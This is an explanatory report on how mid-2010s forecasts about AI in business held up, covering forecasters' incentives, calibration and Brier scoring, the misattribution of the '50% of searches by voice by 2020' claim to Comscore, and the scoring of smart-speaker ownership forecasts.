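# How well mid-2010s industry forecasts about AI in business held up

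## Who forecast what about AI between 2014 and 2018

Between 2014 and 2018, technology research firms, consultancies, company executives and journalists published hundreds of forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) in business. They covered voice assistants, medical software, self-driving cars and how much firms would spend on AI. Each forecast had a deadline, and almost all of the deadlines had passed by December 2026.

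We can therefore ask how many of these forecasts came true and whether some kinds of forecaster did better than others. We can also look for the reasoning that led to the wrong ones, and ask how readers should treat the AI forecasts that companies and analysts publish today.

### What AI could do in those years

The forecasts followed an advance in deep learning, a technique in which a program adjusts the connections in a layered network of simple calculating units to improve the network's answers on a large set of examples. In 2012 a University of Toronto team used deep learning in ImageNet, a yearly contest in labelling photographs, and got about 15% of them wrong, against 26% for the next-best entry. An answer counted as wrong only if the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. In 2015 Microsoft's winning entry got less than 4% wrong. A researcher who tried the task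 himself after practising got about 5% wrong.

Speech recognition also improved. In October 2016, Microsoft researchers reported a system that transcribed recorded telephone conversations about as accurately as professional transcribers, getting roughly six words in a hundred wrong. Earlier that year, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one.

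The products were more modest. Amazon began selling the Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, to invited customers in November 2014. Google released a rival in 2016 and Apple released one in early 2018. People used them to play music, set timers and ask about the weather. Google had been testing self-driving cars since 2009, and by 2016 Uber and several large carmakers also had programmes. In nearly all of these tests a trained person sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, but from late 2017 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, ran some cars in a Phoenix suburb with nobody in the driver's seat. IBM's question-answering system, Watson, had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then put the Watson name on a range of business products, including software that suggested cancer treatments to doctors.

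No product on sale between 2014 and 2018 could write a usable report or hold a long conversation. Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, until 2017, and few commercial products used it before the end of 2018.

### Why businesses wanted dates

Insurers and retailers could learn very little from scores on a photograph-labelling contest about what to buy, or when. If they bought early, they might pay for something that did not work, but if they waited, their rivals might learn to use it first. Managers needed a view on timing even where they were fairly sure of the direction, because budgets, leases and training programmes run for years. Lashinsky (2016) predicted in a *Fortune* newsletter column, *2017 Will Be the Year of AI*, that every industry would spend the coming year asking how AI threatened to upend it.

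Gartner, the largest of the firms that sell research on information technology (IT), tells its clients to treat its predictions as planning assumptions, which a firm accepts provisionally so that it can plan. McCartney (2023), in *Gartner's Top Strategic Predictions for 2024 and Beyond*, advises clients to work out the time horizon of each prediction, watch for "near-term flags" (early signs that it is becoming more or less likely), and expect distant predictions to fail more often than near ones. Gartner used planning assumptions long before the AI forecasts. Holincheck (2002), in *HCM, ERM and B2E Scenario*, a Gartner conference presentation, labelled a prediction about personnel departments a "Strategic Planning Assumption".

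Suppose an insurer renewing the lease on a call centre in 2016 reads that software will handle half of all customer calls by 2020. It could sign for five years instead of ten, record the prediction as the reason, and check each year whether calls at similar insurers are moving to software. Used like this, a prediction can be worth having even if it is more likely than not to fail, because the shorter lease protects the insurer if calls do move. The danger comes when nobody makes the yearly check and the insurer plans as if the prediction were a fact. Gartner (2020) defined a strategic assumption as a plan based on a belief that certain events must occur, and such assumptions ranked first among emerging risks in its survey for the last quarter of 2019.

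Not every client works this way. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, asked several heads of IT what they did with analyst predictions. Greg Morley of United Living gave them little weight in setting strategy, though he found that a prediction paper occasionally helped the business case for a project. Another head of IT, who had subscribed to Gartner for several years, kept the predictions in mind as background but thought they were never specific enough to a firm's own starting point. These interviews are too few to show what is typical, but Morley's answer suggests that forecasts can also help a manager win an argument inside the firm. Suppliers use them in a similar way to defend their product plans.

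### The forecasters and what they had at stake

Most of the claims came from analyst firms, consultancies, company executives, the press, AI researchers, and independent forecasters. They differ in who pays them and in the consequences they face for being wrong.

**Analyst firms** such as Gartner, Forrester and IDC sell research, mostly by subscription. They publish market figures, rankings of suppliers and yearly lists of predictions. According to its annual report for 2016 to the US financial regulator (*Form 10-K*), Gartner had 1,294 analysts and clients in 11,122 enterprises, and earned about 75% of its revenue from subscription services. It reported research revenue of $1.86 billion for that year.

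Analyst firms typically earn money from both the companies that buy technology and those that sell it, as The Holmes Report's *Are tech analyst firms headed for disruption* explained, and people in the trade disagree about whether this matters. In CIO's *Under influence*, Clay Ryder of Zona Research, which served only sellers, called it a conflict of interest to take money from both sides and advise both. Tony Friscia of AMR Research replied that no single seller provided even 1% of his firm's revenue, so none could pressure his analysts. Gartner defends itself in *Independence and Objectivity* by saying that the vast majority of its revenue comes from users of technology and that its analysts may not own shares in companies they cover. These answers deal with favouritism towards one seller, but they do not fully address forecasts about a whole technology, in which analyst firms have their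 own interest. The sooner clients expect AI to change their industry, the more reason they have to pay for advice about it.

Gartner warned investors in its 2016 annual report that its reputation and the demand for its services could suffer if its published views proved wrong. Listed companies disclose almost every risk they can think of, so the warning is weak evidence that clients do leave. *The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010) offers more direct evidence from observing Gartner at work. At one conference, a Gartner analyst took an audience of more than 200 through his old predictions and asked for a show of hands on each. He had predicted in 1996 that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. Few hands went up. He then asked how many campuses had courses that were partly online, got a few more hands, and moved on. The audience laughed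 at several points, and the failures seemed to do him no harm.

Gartner took much more care over its rankings of suppliers, which can reduce a named company's sales. One analyst told Pollock and Williams that as many as 17 people might review a large or controversial piece before publication. The two researchers concluded that broad predictions were not subject to this kind of accountability and called them "visions let loose". Their case study covers a single firm, and the conference audience worked in university IT, so it cannot show how often clients forgive a bad forecast. The finding is still plausible because of when clients pay. Gartner's research contracts typically run for a year or more, and a client on a one-year contract who reads a five-year prediction will have made four renewal decisions before the deadline.

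**Consultancies** such as McKinsey, PwC and Accenture earn fees for projects and give many of their forecasts away. The trade site Consultancy.uk, in *Five predictions for 2025, revisited* (2025), called such publications the industry's bread and butter, saying they show off its knowledge and give business leaders reasons to seek outside help. A report that AI will transform banking within five years can therefore pay for itself within a month of publication through the client calls it prompts. A wrong forecast would hurt the firm mainly if a client remembered it when the next contract came up.

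**Company executives** forecast their own products in interviews, at launches and in calls with investors. They know more than outsiders about the state of the work and have some control over the launch date. They also have the most to gain from announcing an early date, which can attract money, staff and customers before the product exists. Pollock and Williams quote an earlier argument by Geels and Smit that innovators set their first promises high to win sponsors and protect the project while it develops. On that view, an over-optimistic date may be deliberate. Executives who miss their dates can lose investors' trust and sometimes face lawsuits, though US law shields many forward-looking statements by listed companies if suitable warnings accompany them.

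**The press** makes its money from subscriptions, advertising and, increasingly, events. In his column on the year of AI, Lashinsky also announced that Andrew Ng, then head of research at the Chinese technology company Baidu, would speak at a *Fortune* dinner the following week. Journalists make some forecasts themselves but mostly pass on other people's. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) summarised a study of eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, which was nearly twice the share that relied on academics. Twelve per cent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. A date that appears in ten newspapers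 may therefore have come from one executive, and counting it as ten forecasts would overstate how many people independently believed it.

**AI researchers** draw salaries from universities or company laboratories and build their reputations on papers. Their forecasts come mostly from surveys. In 2016, for example, Katja Grace and colleagues asked several hundred researchers when machines would match people at various tasks. The accuracy of an anonymous survey answer has no effect on a researcher's pay or reputation. Researchers who run company laboratories or leave to start firms also have an executive's incentives.

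**Independent forecasters** include sceptics and crowds. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, posted a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review it every year. Metaculus, a website that opened in 2015, collects probabilities from volunteers and scores them. Neither kind of forecasting pays much, and the main thing these forecasters can lose is their good public record. A sceptic can easily look good by repeatedly predicting that not much will happen by next year.

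### Five kinds of forecast

People who disagree about whether a technology "arrived" on time often have different claims in mind. The examples below are invented and all concern one imaginary machine.

| Kind of forecast | What it is about | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a system will be able to do in a test or demonstration | By 2018 a robot arm will pack a mixed bag of groceries in a laboratory as fast as a person. |
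| Deployment | Regular use outside tests | By 2019 a supermarket chain will use such arms every working day in one of its warehouses. |
| Adoption | How many people or firms will use something, or how often | By 2021, 30% of large supermarket chains will use them. |
| Market | Yearly revenue or spending in a category that the forecaster defines | Worldwide sales of grocery-packing robots will reach $2 billion in 2021. |
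| Labour | The number or pay of workers in an occupation | By 2022 supermarkets will employ a fifth fewer packers than in 2016. |

The first forecast could come true on schedule and all the others could still fail. In the laboratory, the arm handles fifty familiar items under good light, but the warehouse stocks thirty thousand, including eggs and leaking bags of flour, and a stoppage there delays the lorries. Even if one chain gets the arm working, others may find that packers cost less, or may have signed long contracts for different equipment. A chain that installs the arms may still hire more packers because its online orders are growing.

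A market forecast can also come true without the technology it names coming into use, because the forecaster defines the category. Sales of "grocery-packing robots" might reach $2 billion if the category includes conveyor belts and weighing machines, even if the robot arm never leaves the laboratory.

### Confidence and calibration

Forecasters also differ in how sure they are. A forecaster is well calibrated at a given level of confidence if that confidence matches the results. For example, it should rain on about a fifth of the days given a 20% chance of rain. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American programmes that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities.

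Weather forecasts are not always well calibrated. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States with the rain that fell. The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts of a 40% to 90% chance could be used without adjustment. But rain followed only 5.5% of its 4,930 same-day forecasts of a 20% chance, or about 270, where good calibration would have meant nearly 1,000.

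Bickel and Kim argue that forecasters of any kind should be well calibrated even about distant events, which are harder to predict, because a forecaster who knows less can state a less extreme probability. They add that calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. It rained on roughly 21% of the days in their data, so a forecaster who gave a 21% chance of rain every day would have been well calibrated but would not have helped anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

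Some earlier analyst forecasts included a probability. Gartner's *DBMS Spending and Deployment Trends* (2006) gave a 0.7 probability that MySQL, a database program, would be a serious choice for critical business systems by 2008. Holincheck predicted in 2002, also with a probability of 0.7, that personnel departments would drive workforce strategy in only 30% of enterprises by 2007. Readers can easily mistake the quantity being forecast, here 30%, for the analyst's confidence in the forecast, especially when no probability is given, as is the case throughout the list McCartney published in 2023.

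A forecaster's calibration can't be checked without stated probabilities. Suppose four of a firm's ten predictions fail. Its analysts should have expected that if they were 60% sure of each, but they were badly overconfident if they were 95% sure. The sentence "by 2020 this will happen" could express either level of confidence. Reading it as a claim of certainty would be harsh, since a single failure would then show bad calibration, and reading it as "more likely than not" would allow nearly half of such predictions to fail. Even when forecasts state probabilities, a scorer needs a batch of them, because one failure at 0.7 proves very little. The scorer can then check calibration and calculate measures such as the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. If a forecast gives only a date and a figure, the scorer can still establish whether it came true and, if not, how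 far out or how late it was.

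## Turning a headline prediction into a claim that can be scored

Two careful people can reach opposite verdicts on the same forecast because they read its terms differently. "By 2020" could mean before the year began or before it ended, and a count of firms using chatbots could include every firm that has tried one or only those that use one with customers every day. Scorers can't avoid these choices, but they can make them in a fixed order and write them down, so a reader who disputes a verdict can see which choice produced it.

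### From headline to verdict

The scorer first looks for the forecaster's earliest statement, in the forecaster's own words if possible. People who pass a forecast on tend to drop its conditions, so scoring their version may mean blaming the forecaster for a claim he or she never made. Using the earliest statement is a little hard on forecasters, because they made it with the least information. When a forecaster repeats a forecast, it counts as a new one only if the deadline changes, so an executive who promises a product "next year" four years running has made four forecasts.

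Next, the scorer copies out the exact quantity, the population (the people, firms or events being counted), the place and the date. Suppose an analyst wrote in 2016 that half of customers would use chatbots by 2020. The analyst may not have said which customers, in which countries, or whether one chat in four years counts as use. The more generously the scorer interprets such gaps, the higher the hit rate. Here, "by 2020" means by 31 December 2020, a year later than the strictest reading, and "in five years" runs from the day of the statement.

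The scorer then picks a resolution source, the data that will be used to judge the forecast. The forecaster should not control it. An analyst firm that forecasts a $10 billion market and later measures that market itself can bring the two figures closer by changing what it counts, perhaps without meaning to. But outsiders rarely measure exactly what was forecast. A statistics office may publish figures for software spending when the forecast was about AI software. And sometimes only the forecaster has the data, as when a company predicts what its own customers will do.

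The scorer should make all these decisions before looking at the result. If one survey finds 40% of large firms using AI in 2020, and another, which leaves out trials, finds 15%, a scorer who has seen both numbers can pass or fail a forecast of 30% by choosing between them. Anyone scoring the forecasts of the 2010s today already knows something about how things turned out, but they can still write down the rule before opening the data, and report both verdicts where two readings are equally reasonable.

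There are four possible verdicts:

- **Came true:** the data show the stated event or quantity by the deadline.
- **Came true late:** it happened after the deadline, but by December 2026.
- **Wrong:** the data show that the forecast failed at its deadline, and nothing shows that it came true later.
- **Cannot be scored:** the wording is too vague, or nobody has published usable data.

A market's size will almost never match a forecast exactly, so a forecast of a single figure counts as true if it was between 20% below and 25% above the actual figure. That cut-off is arbitrary, which is a good reason to give the size of the error as well. A forecast of "at least" some amount counts as true if the actual figure reached that amount.

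A forecast that came true late counts as a miss in the hit rate. The late category also favours forecasts with early deadlines, since a forecast for 2018 has had eight years after its deadline to come true and a forecast for 2025 has had only one. The "cannot be scored" category favours vague forecasters, who can avoid misses by never saying anything definite. Any report of a hit rate should therefore include the number of unscorable forecasts.

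Choosing which forecasts to score can distort a hit rate more than any of these steps. People remember spectacular failures, and journalists write about the worst predictions of the decade far more often than about an analyst who correctly expected a market to grow by 9%. Someone who collected forecasts from such articles would conclude that nearly all forecasts fail.

Whether a later section scores a forecast therefore depends on what people knew before its deadline. A forecast qualifies if a named person, organisation or survey made it publicly from 2014 to 2018 and it concerned voice assistants, medical AI, self-driving cars or the business use of AI. Its deadline must have fallen by December 2026, and other people must have noticed it before then. If one document contains several such forecasts on a subject, they all count, including any that are dull or correct. The rule still favours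 bold claims, which attract more notice and probably fail more often. The hit rates therefore apply to forecasts that a business reader was likely to come across, and are a poor guide to the far larger number of routine ones.

### Measuring the size of the error

A verdict of "wrong" covers both near misses and wild ones. For quantities, the ratio error separates them:

Ratio error = forecast quantity ÷ actual quantity

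A forecast of $10 billion for a market that reached $4 billion has a ratio error of 2.5. If the two figures were swapped, the ratio error would be 0.4, which is wrong by the same factor in the other direction. The measure favors forecasts about things that are already common. If 40% of firms use a product today and an analyst forecasts 50%, the ratio error will be only 1.25 even if nothing changes.

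For events, the matching measure is the delay:

Delay = year in which it happened − year in the forecast

If it still has not happened, the delay so far runs to December 2026 and will keep growing. A third formula, the compound annual growth rate, helps to show what a forecast assumed:

Growth rate = (later figure ÷ starting figure)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

Forecasts with probabilities allow a Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. In its usual form for yes-or-no questions it is the mean of (p − o)²:

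Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ(p − o)²

The score is the average of (p − o)² over N forecasts, where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If eight of ten forecasts made at 80% come true, each success adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each failure adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 0.32 + 1.28 = 1.60, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.16. If only three come true, the total is 0.12 + 4.48 = 4.60 and the score is 0.46.

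Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would score 0.25 in both cases. The forecaster with three successes would have done better to say 50% each time, and better still to say 30%, which would have scored 0.21. The forecaster with eight successes was perfectly calibrated but scored 0.16 rather than 0 because they could not tell which two predictions would fail.

When forecasts came without probabilities, their hit rate still limits what the Brier score could have been. Suppose a forecaster was equally sure of every forecast, at some probability p above 50%, and a share h came true. The score is then h(1 − p)² + (1 − h)p², which exceeds 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, by (p − 0.5)(p + 0.5 − 2h). If half or fewer of the forecasts came true, that difference is positive for every possible p, so the forecaster did worse than someone who always said 50%. If more than three quarters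 came true, the difference is negative for every possible p, so the forecaster did better. Between those limits, the result depends on p. The test is rough, because real forecasters are surer of some things than of others, but it can be used on a list of flat statements that something "will" happen.

### How Baidu's forecast became Comscore's

By 2019 the claim that half of all searches would be by voice by 2020 was widespread in online marketing. *No, 2020 will not be the year of voice search* (2019), by the Canadian marketing agency Adviso, complained that several speakers had repeated it at conferences in a single week, and that consultants were using it to make clients feel they had to act quickly. Many articles credited the claim to Comscore, a firm that measures internet audiences, but it came from Baidu, China's largest search engine.

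Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, made the earliest dated statement at a company conference in Beijing on 3 September 2014. Gao (2014), in *Voice searches poised for huge growth, li says*, reported that Li expected voice and picture searches to overtake text within five years, and that voice already made up nearly 10% of Baidu's search requests. China Internet Watch's *Baidu World 2014* (2014) gave the forecast as more than 50% of all searches. Baidu had a project to promote at the time. *Baidu Builds Largest Computer Brain for Online Queries* (2014), a Bloomberg story, presented Li's forecast alongside an interview with Andrew Ng, Baidu's new chief scientist, about the huge computer cluster he was building to recognise images.

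Ng gave the now-famous version in an interview with *Fast Company* magazine the same month. As quoted by Adviso, the magazine reported that about 10% of Baidu's queries were by voice and a much smaller share by image. Ng forecast that if progress continued at its current rate, in "five years time at least 50% of all searches" would be through images or speech. He repeated the forecast at a meetup in San Francisco on 17 September, where, according to VentureBeat's *AI expert predicts half of web searches will soon be speech* (2014), he told the audience that "50 percent of queries will be on speech or images".

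In full, Ng's forecast was that voice and images together would make up at least 50% of searches by September 2019. It is less clear which searches he meant, because he started from Baidu's own queries, nearly all of them Chinese, and then spoke of "all searches". To go from 10% to 50% in five years, the share would have to grow by about 38% a year, or slightly less if the starting figure includes images. Adviso notes that Baidu's voice search had existed for only two years. If its share had kept rising by the same five percentage points a year, it would have reached only 35% by 2019, so "current rate" must have meant compound growth.

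There were also reasons to expect voice search to catch on in China in particular. *Fast Company* pointed out that many Chinese users were coming online for the first time by phone and were not used to typing searches. Chinese is also awkward to type on a small phone. These reasons do not easily apply to an office worker in Chicago with a keyboard, but people soon repeated the forecast without mentioning them.

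The wording began to lose precision inside Baidu. Jennifer Li, its finance chief, spoke at a *Fortune* event that November, and *Baidu's CFO on the future of search* (Cendrowski, 2014) reported her forecast with no date except "soon".

Mary Meeker, a partner at the venture-capital firm Kleiner Perkins, then brought the forecast to a much larger audience through her yearly slides on internet trends, which were widely read in the technology industry. *2016 Internet Trends Report* (Meeker, 2016) presented voice as a new way of using computers. Search Engine Watch's *What does Meeker's Internet Trends report tell us about voice search?* (2016) described a timeline in the slides that placed Ng's forecast at 2020, next to figures for Google and Bing. Five years from September 2014 is September 2019, so judging the forecast at the end of 2020 would give Ng fifteen extra months.

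Some summaries of the slides made the forecast period appear to start later than it did. Price (2016), in *Reference*, passed on a summary by the news site Recode that said "in five years" without giving a starting date, and Search Engine Journal's *Mary Meeker's 2016 Internet Trends Report* (2016) used the same phrase. Anyone reading them in June 2016 would have taken the forecast to run to 2021.

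By autumn 2016, people were crediting the forecast to Comscore. The marketing agency Edit reproduces a tweet of 3 November 2016 that credits the firm, "via" another Twitter user, with the forecast that "50% of all searches will be voice searches by 2020". Bizibl's *Just say it*, an undated marketing article, also credits Comscore but names no report. Practical Ecommerce's *Consumers Search by Voice. Do You Listen?* set the forecast beside a real Comscore figure, that one in two American smartphone owners used voice search. That figure counts people rather than searches, but the two are easy to confuse. It dates from December 2017, too late to explain how the mistake started, but it may have made the mistake more believable.

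In January 2020, Brodie Clark, who writes about search-engine optimisation (getting websites to rank well in search results), asked Comscore about the prediction. The firm replied that it had never published it and pointed him to Ng. When he asked what it had done to correct the record, it said it explained the matter to anyone who asked. SISTRIX, which sells search-analysis software, had also looked through a Comscore presentation on the future of voice and found no such statistic.

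The claim kept circulating after it had been corrected and after its deadline had passed. Cisco's *The voice recognition revolution and screenless searching* (2019) attributed it to unnamed studies. KommandoTech's *41 Voice Search Statistics You Need to Hear in 2026* still lists it among its key statistics for the year. Further down, the same page explains that Ng made the forecast in 2014, that it included images, and that people often misquote it.

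| Date | Who passed it on | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Baidu's finance chief, in Cendrowski | "Soon" replaced the five-year deadline. |
| June 2016 | Meeker | The deadline moved from September 2019 to 2020, and the condition about the rate of progress disappeared. |
| June 2016 | Price and Search Engine Journal | The five years started again, which moved the deadline to 2021. |
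| November 2016 | The tweet in Edit | Images disappeared, and Comscore replaced Ng. |
| January 2019 | Cisco | "Studies" replaced any named forecaster, so that a guess looked like a research finding. |
| 2026 | KommandoTech | The deadline was years in the past, but the sentence still said "will be". |

### Did half of all searches move to voice?

The companies that could settle the question have mostly not published their figures. Christi Olson, who promoted search at Microsoft, said in The Drum's *Getting ahead before the boom of voice search* (2018) that Bing, Google and Alexa were not sharing their voice queries. Adviso noted a year later that neither Google nor Baidu had recently published the share of searches made by voice.

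Google did release one figure for voice search, 20%, in May 2016, but people soon disagreed about which searches it covered. Rao (2016), in *5 Big Takeaways From Mary Meeker's Widely-Read Internet Report*, applied it to mobile searches on Android phones. Search Engine Watch limited it to searches in Google's Android app in the United States, and SISTRIX applied it to all American searches. SISTRIX adds that Google counted commands to the phone, such as "call X" or "set the alarm", as voice queries. Most people would not call these searches, so the true share was probably lower. Meeker's slides had the same problem, because they tracked the growth of voice search partly through the phrases "call mom" and "navigate home".

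The remaining evidence comes from surveys, which count people rather than searches. They are still good enough to test the popular version of the forecast, that voice alone would account for half of all searches by the end of 2020. Search Engine Land reported an Adobe survey, released in July 2019, in which 48% of consumers used voice for general web searches. If these consumers searched about as often as everyone else, voice would have accounted for just under half of searches even if they made all of theirs by voice.

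Adviso cites a 2018 survey of 2,000 American mobile users that makes the target look further off. In it, 23% used voice searches or commands at least once a day, and 40% never did. Even if the daily users spoke every search, the other 37%, who used voice less than once a day, would have had to speak nearly three quarters of theirs to meet the target.

Voice use does not seem to have risen much afterwards. SISTRIX collected 26,720 survey answers in Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States in December 2017 and another 7,620 in November 2019, and found no significant growth. Adobe's *15 mind-blowing stats about voice assistants* (2020) cites a Forrester finding that people still rarely used smart speakers for online searches. Forrester had earlier called voice search "incredibly over-hyped" in *Voice Search Will Eventually Revolutionize Search Marketing*.

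The popular version was therefore wrong, but it is much harder to say by how much. ICS-digital's *Voice Search Won't Take Over by 2020* (2019) put the share closer to 13%, which would make the ratio error about 3.8, but it credited the number only to "some estimations". Google's 20% would give 2.5, but that figure was four years old by the deadline and included commands. The forecast was probably two to four times too high. None of these data are later than 2020, so they cannot show whether or when the forecast later came true.

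Ng's original forecast has to be scored twice because it is unclear whose searches he meant. If he meant all searches everywhere, it was wrong too, though the evidence is weaker because the voice surveys leave out image searches. Even if voice had reached 20% of all searches by September 2019, image searches would have had to make up another 30%. According to Search Engine Watch, Bing had only just begun to let people search with their phone cameras in April 2016, and only in its iPhone app in the United States.

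If he meant Baidu's own queries, the forecast cannot be scored, because Baidu controls the data. The last public signs were encouraging. Meeker's slides showed daily use of Baidu's speech recognition growing about fourfold between spring 2014 and early 2016, or more than doubling each year. That was well above the 38% a year that the forecast required, but the figure covered all of Baidu's products and was not a share of searches. Baidu would have had good reason to announce that voice and images had passed half of searches, so the lack of an announcement counts slightly against the forecast.

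In June 2019, close to the forecast's deadline, the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) asked Chinese internet users about their search habits for an official survey, *2019年中国网民搜索引擎使用情况研究报告* (2019). Such a survey can show how many people have tried searching by voice or picture, but people can't reliably recall what share of their searches they made that way. CNNIC also observed that specialised phone apps had drawn users away from search engines, which makes the forecast even harder to score. One of Ng's examples in 2014 was pointing a phone at a handbag to find out which model it was. A shopper who does that inside a shopping app has searched by image, much as he expected, but Baidu never receives the query.

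A tally of forecasters scores each forecast by its literal wording. This one said "all searches", so it was wrong, and it counts as one miss for Baidu's executives, however many articles repeated it. A scorer who started from the 2018 articles would have recorded the miss against Comscore, which never made the forecast.

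## Scoring the forecasts about voice assistants

Ng's forecast about search was one of many about voice assistants, programs such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri that respond to spoken requests. Other forecasters predicted how people would use their phones, how many homes would have a smart speaker like the Echo and how much people would buy by talking to one. Ownership is the easiest to score, because survey firms ask about it every year. The evidence on use, shopping and voice search is less direct and comes mostly from surveys and documents that reached the press.

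### Gartner's forecasts about phones, browsing and apps

Each October Gartner presents ten predictions to a conference of IT managers in Orlando. One prediction in Gartner (2015) was that by 2020 "smart agents will facilitate 40 percent of mobile interactions" and a "postapp era" would begin to dominate. The agents, which included virtual personal assistants, would learn from users' behaviour and eventually act for them.

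If "smart agents" means assistants that people speak to, the forecast was wrong. In a survey for NPR and Edison Research's *The Smart Audio Report 2022* (2022), 51% of American adults online said in 2020 that they ever used a voice assistant on a smartphone. For assistants to handle 40% of what all these adults did on their phones, the 51% would have had to use them for nearly four fifths of their own phone activity. But the forecast can't be scored as worded, because "other agents" could include the software that suggests the next word in a text message, and on that reading the share may have passed 40% before Gartner made the forecast.

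A year later Gartner (2016) forecast that by 2020 "30 percent of web browsing sessions will be done without a screen". It reasoned that Google Home and the Echo would let people browse while they drove, cooked or walked. *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026), Edison Research's yearly American survey, reports that 33% of people aged 12 or over owned a smart speaker in early 2021. To reach the target in the United States alone, owners would have had to do about nine tenths of their browsing through the speaker. Some people also used assistants in their cars, but they can hardly have made up the difference. The forecast was wrong, though its ratio error can't be calculated without a count of screenless sessions.

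Gartner's own figures should have raised doubts about the 30% forecast. Two weeks earlier, Gartner (2016) had forecast in a press release that only 3.3% of the world's households would own a smart speaker by 2020. Even if all those households had stopped using screens, they could not plausibly have produced 30% of the world's browsing.

The same conference list included a forecast that "20 percent of brands will abandon their mobile apps" by 2019. Gartner expected companies to compare their disappointing apps with cheaper alternatives and let the apps expire. The forecast cannot be scored, partly because the press release doesn't define a brand. TechCentral.ie's *By 2020, you’ll talk more to machines than a spouse*, a report of the talk, uses "major brands", a much smaller group. In later research quoted in ITPro's *Gartner*, the firm still argued that apps were missing their expected returns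 and that brands were moving to bots inside messaging services. That is a reason to expect brands to abandon their apps, but it doesn't show how many did. Counts of apps removed from an app store wouldn't show this either, because they mix large retailers with hobbyists who lost interest.

Daryl Plummer, who presented the list, also told the audience that by 2020 the average person would "have more conversations with bots than with their spouse". The line does not appear in the press release, and CMO's *Gartner’s 10 strategic predictions for 2017….and beyond* described it as somewhat tongue in cheek, so the tally excludes it. Taken literally, it was wrong. In the NPR and Edison survey, 52% of people who used voice assistants in spring 2020 did so at least once a day. Since 62% of adults used one on any device two years later, no more than about a third of adults can have spoken to an assistant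 on a typical day in 2020.

CMO reports that Plummer claimed 78% accuracy for previous years' predictions. A reader would need the verdict on each prediction to check that figure. A lenient scorer could interpret words like "facilitate" and "abandon" broadly enough to count doubtful predictions as correct.

### How many homes bought a speaker

The share of Americans aged 12 or over who owned a smart speaker rose from 7% in early 2017 to 36% in early 2023, according to Edison Research. Forecasters predicted much of this growth, though most expected more.

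Forrester forecast in 2017 that 66.3 million American households, or 51%, would have a smart speaker by 2022, as the trade site Voicebot reported in *Forrester Smart Speaker Forecast*. Juniper Research, a British analyst firm, forecast that 55% of American homes would have them by the same year, for a total of more than 175 million speakers, according to Pipeline's *Amazon Echo & Google Home to Reside in Over 50% of US Households*. In February 2018 the consultancy OC&C forecast in its press release *Voice shopping in the UK to be worth £3.5bn by 2022* that ownership in Britain would rise from 10% of households to about 50% by 2022. It expected a rise from 13% to 55% for the United States and Britain together, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Voice commerce to change retail landscape*.

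Edison runs its survey at the start of the year, so its 2023 figure is the closest to the end of 2022. The best source for Britain is Ofcom, the communications regulator, which found smart speakers in 39% of households in 2022 (reported by Mann, 2022, in *Research*).

| Forecast for 2022 | Nearest measurement | Ratio error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester: 51% of US homes | 36% of Americans | 1.4 | Wrong |
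| Juniper: 55% of US homes | 36% of Americans | 1.5 | Wrong |
| Juniper: over 175 million speakers in US homes | About 120 million or about 210 million | 1.5 or 0.8 | Depends on the count |
| OC&C: about 50% of UK homes | 39% of UK homes | 1.3 | Wrong, narrowly |
| OC&C: 55% of US and UK homes together | About 37% | 1.5 | Wrong |

These are fairly small errors for a product that was three years old. An assumption in 2017 that American ownership would stay at 7% would have been too low by a factor of five. Two of the verdicts are close. OC&C's release gives the figure as "almost half" in one place and "c.50%" in another, and 48% would have passed. Forrester forecast the share of households, while Edison counts people. A household counts as an owner if any member has a speaker, so the household share may have been higher than 36%, and 41% would have been enough for Forrester's forecast to pass.

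The number of speakers is harder to establish. Statista's *Smart Speakers* reports that NPR and Edison counted 157 million in American homes at the end of 2019. If that number then rose in line with ownership, it would have reached about 210 million by early 2023, well above Juniper's figure. But 157 million is almost exactly the 60 million adults who owned a speaker multiplied by 2.6, the average number per household, so the speakers in a home shared by two of these adults would be counted twice. Multiplying 2.6 by the number of households with a speaker instead gives about 120 million in early 2023, too few to meet Juniper's forecast.

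The most cautious forecast held up best. The world had roughly two billion households in 2020, so Gartner's forecast of 3.3% meant about 66 million with a speaker. The United States and Britain probably accounted for about 48 million, and China, where Alibaba and others sold their own speakers, could easily have accounted for the rest. The forecast was almost certainly not too high, but it would take a worldwide household survey to show whether it was close or too low. Gartner (2017) raised its spending forecast in August of that year, from $2.1 billion by 2020 to $3.52 billion by 2021.

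Many readers saw a very different version of this forecast. Voicebot's *Gartner Predicts 75% of US Households will Have Smart Speakers by 2020*, citing the newsletter *Inside Radio*, added that another 20% of households would have two devices and 5% three or more. In Gartner's release, the same three numbers describe only households that already own a speaker: 75% of them would have one, 20% two and 5% three or more. Somebody had apparently mistaken a share of owners for a share of all American homes. The mistaken version was about 2.3 times too high, but as with Comscore and voice search, the firm named in the headline did not make that forecast.

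### Shopping by voice

OC&C's forecast of ownership supported a bolder one, that shopping through smart speakers in the United States and Britain would grow from $2 billion to $40 billion by 2022. Fox Business' *Voice shopping sales to reach $40B by 2022* confirms that the figure covered only those two countries. OC&C expected the British part to grow from £0.2 billion to £3.5 billion, which its *The talking shop* (2018) put at 3% of all online spending.

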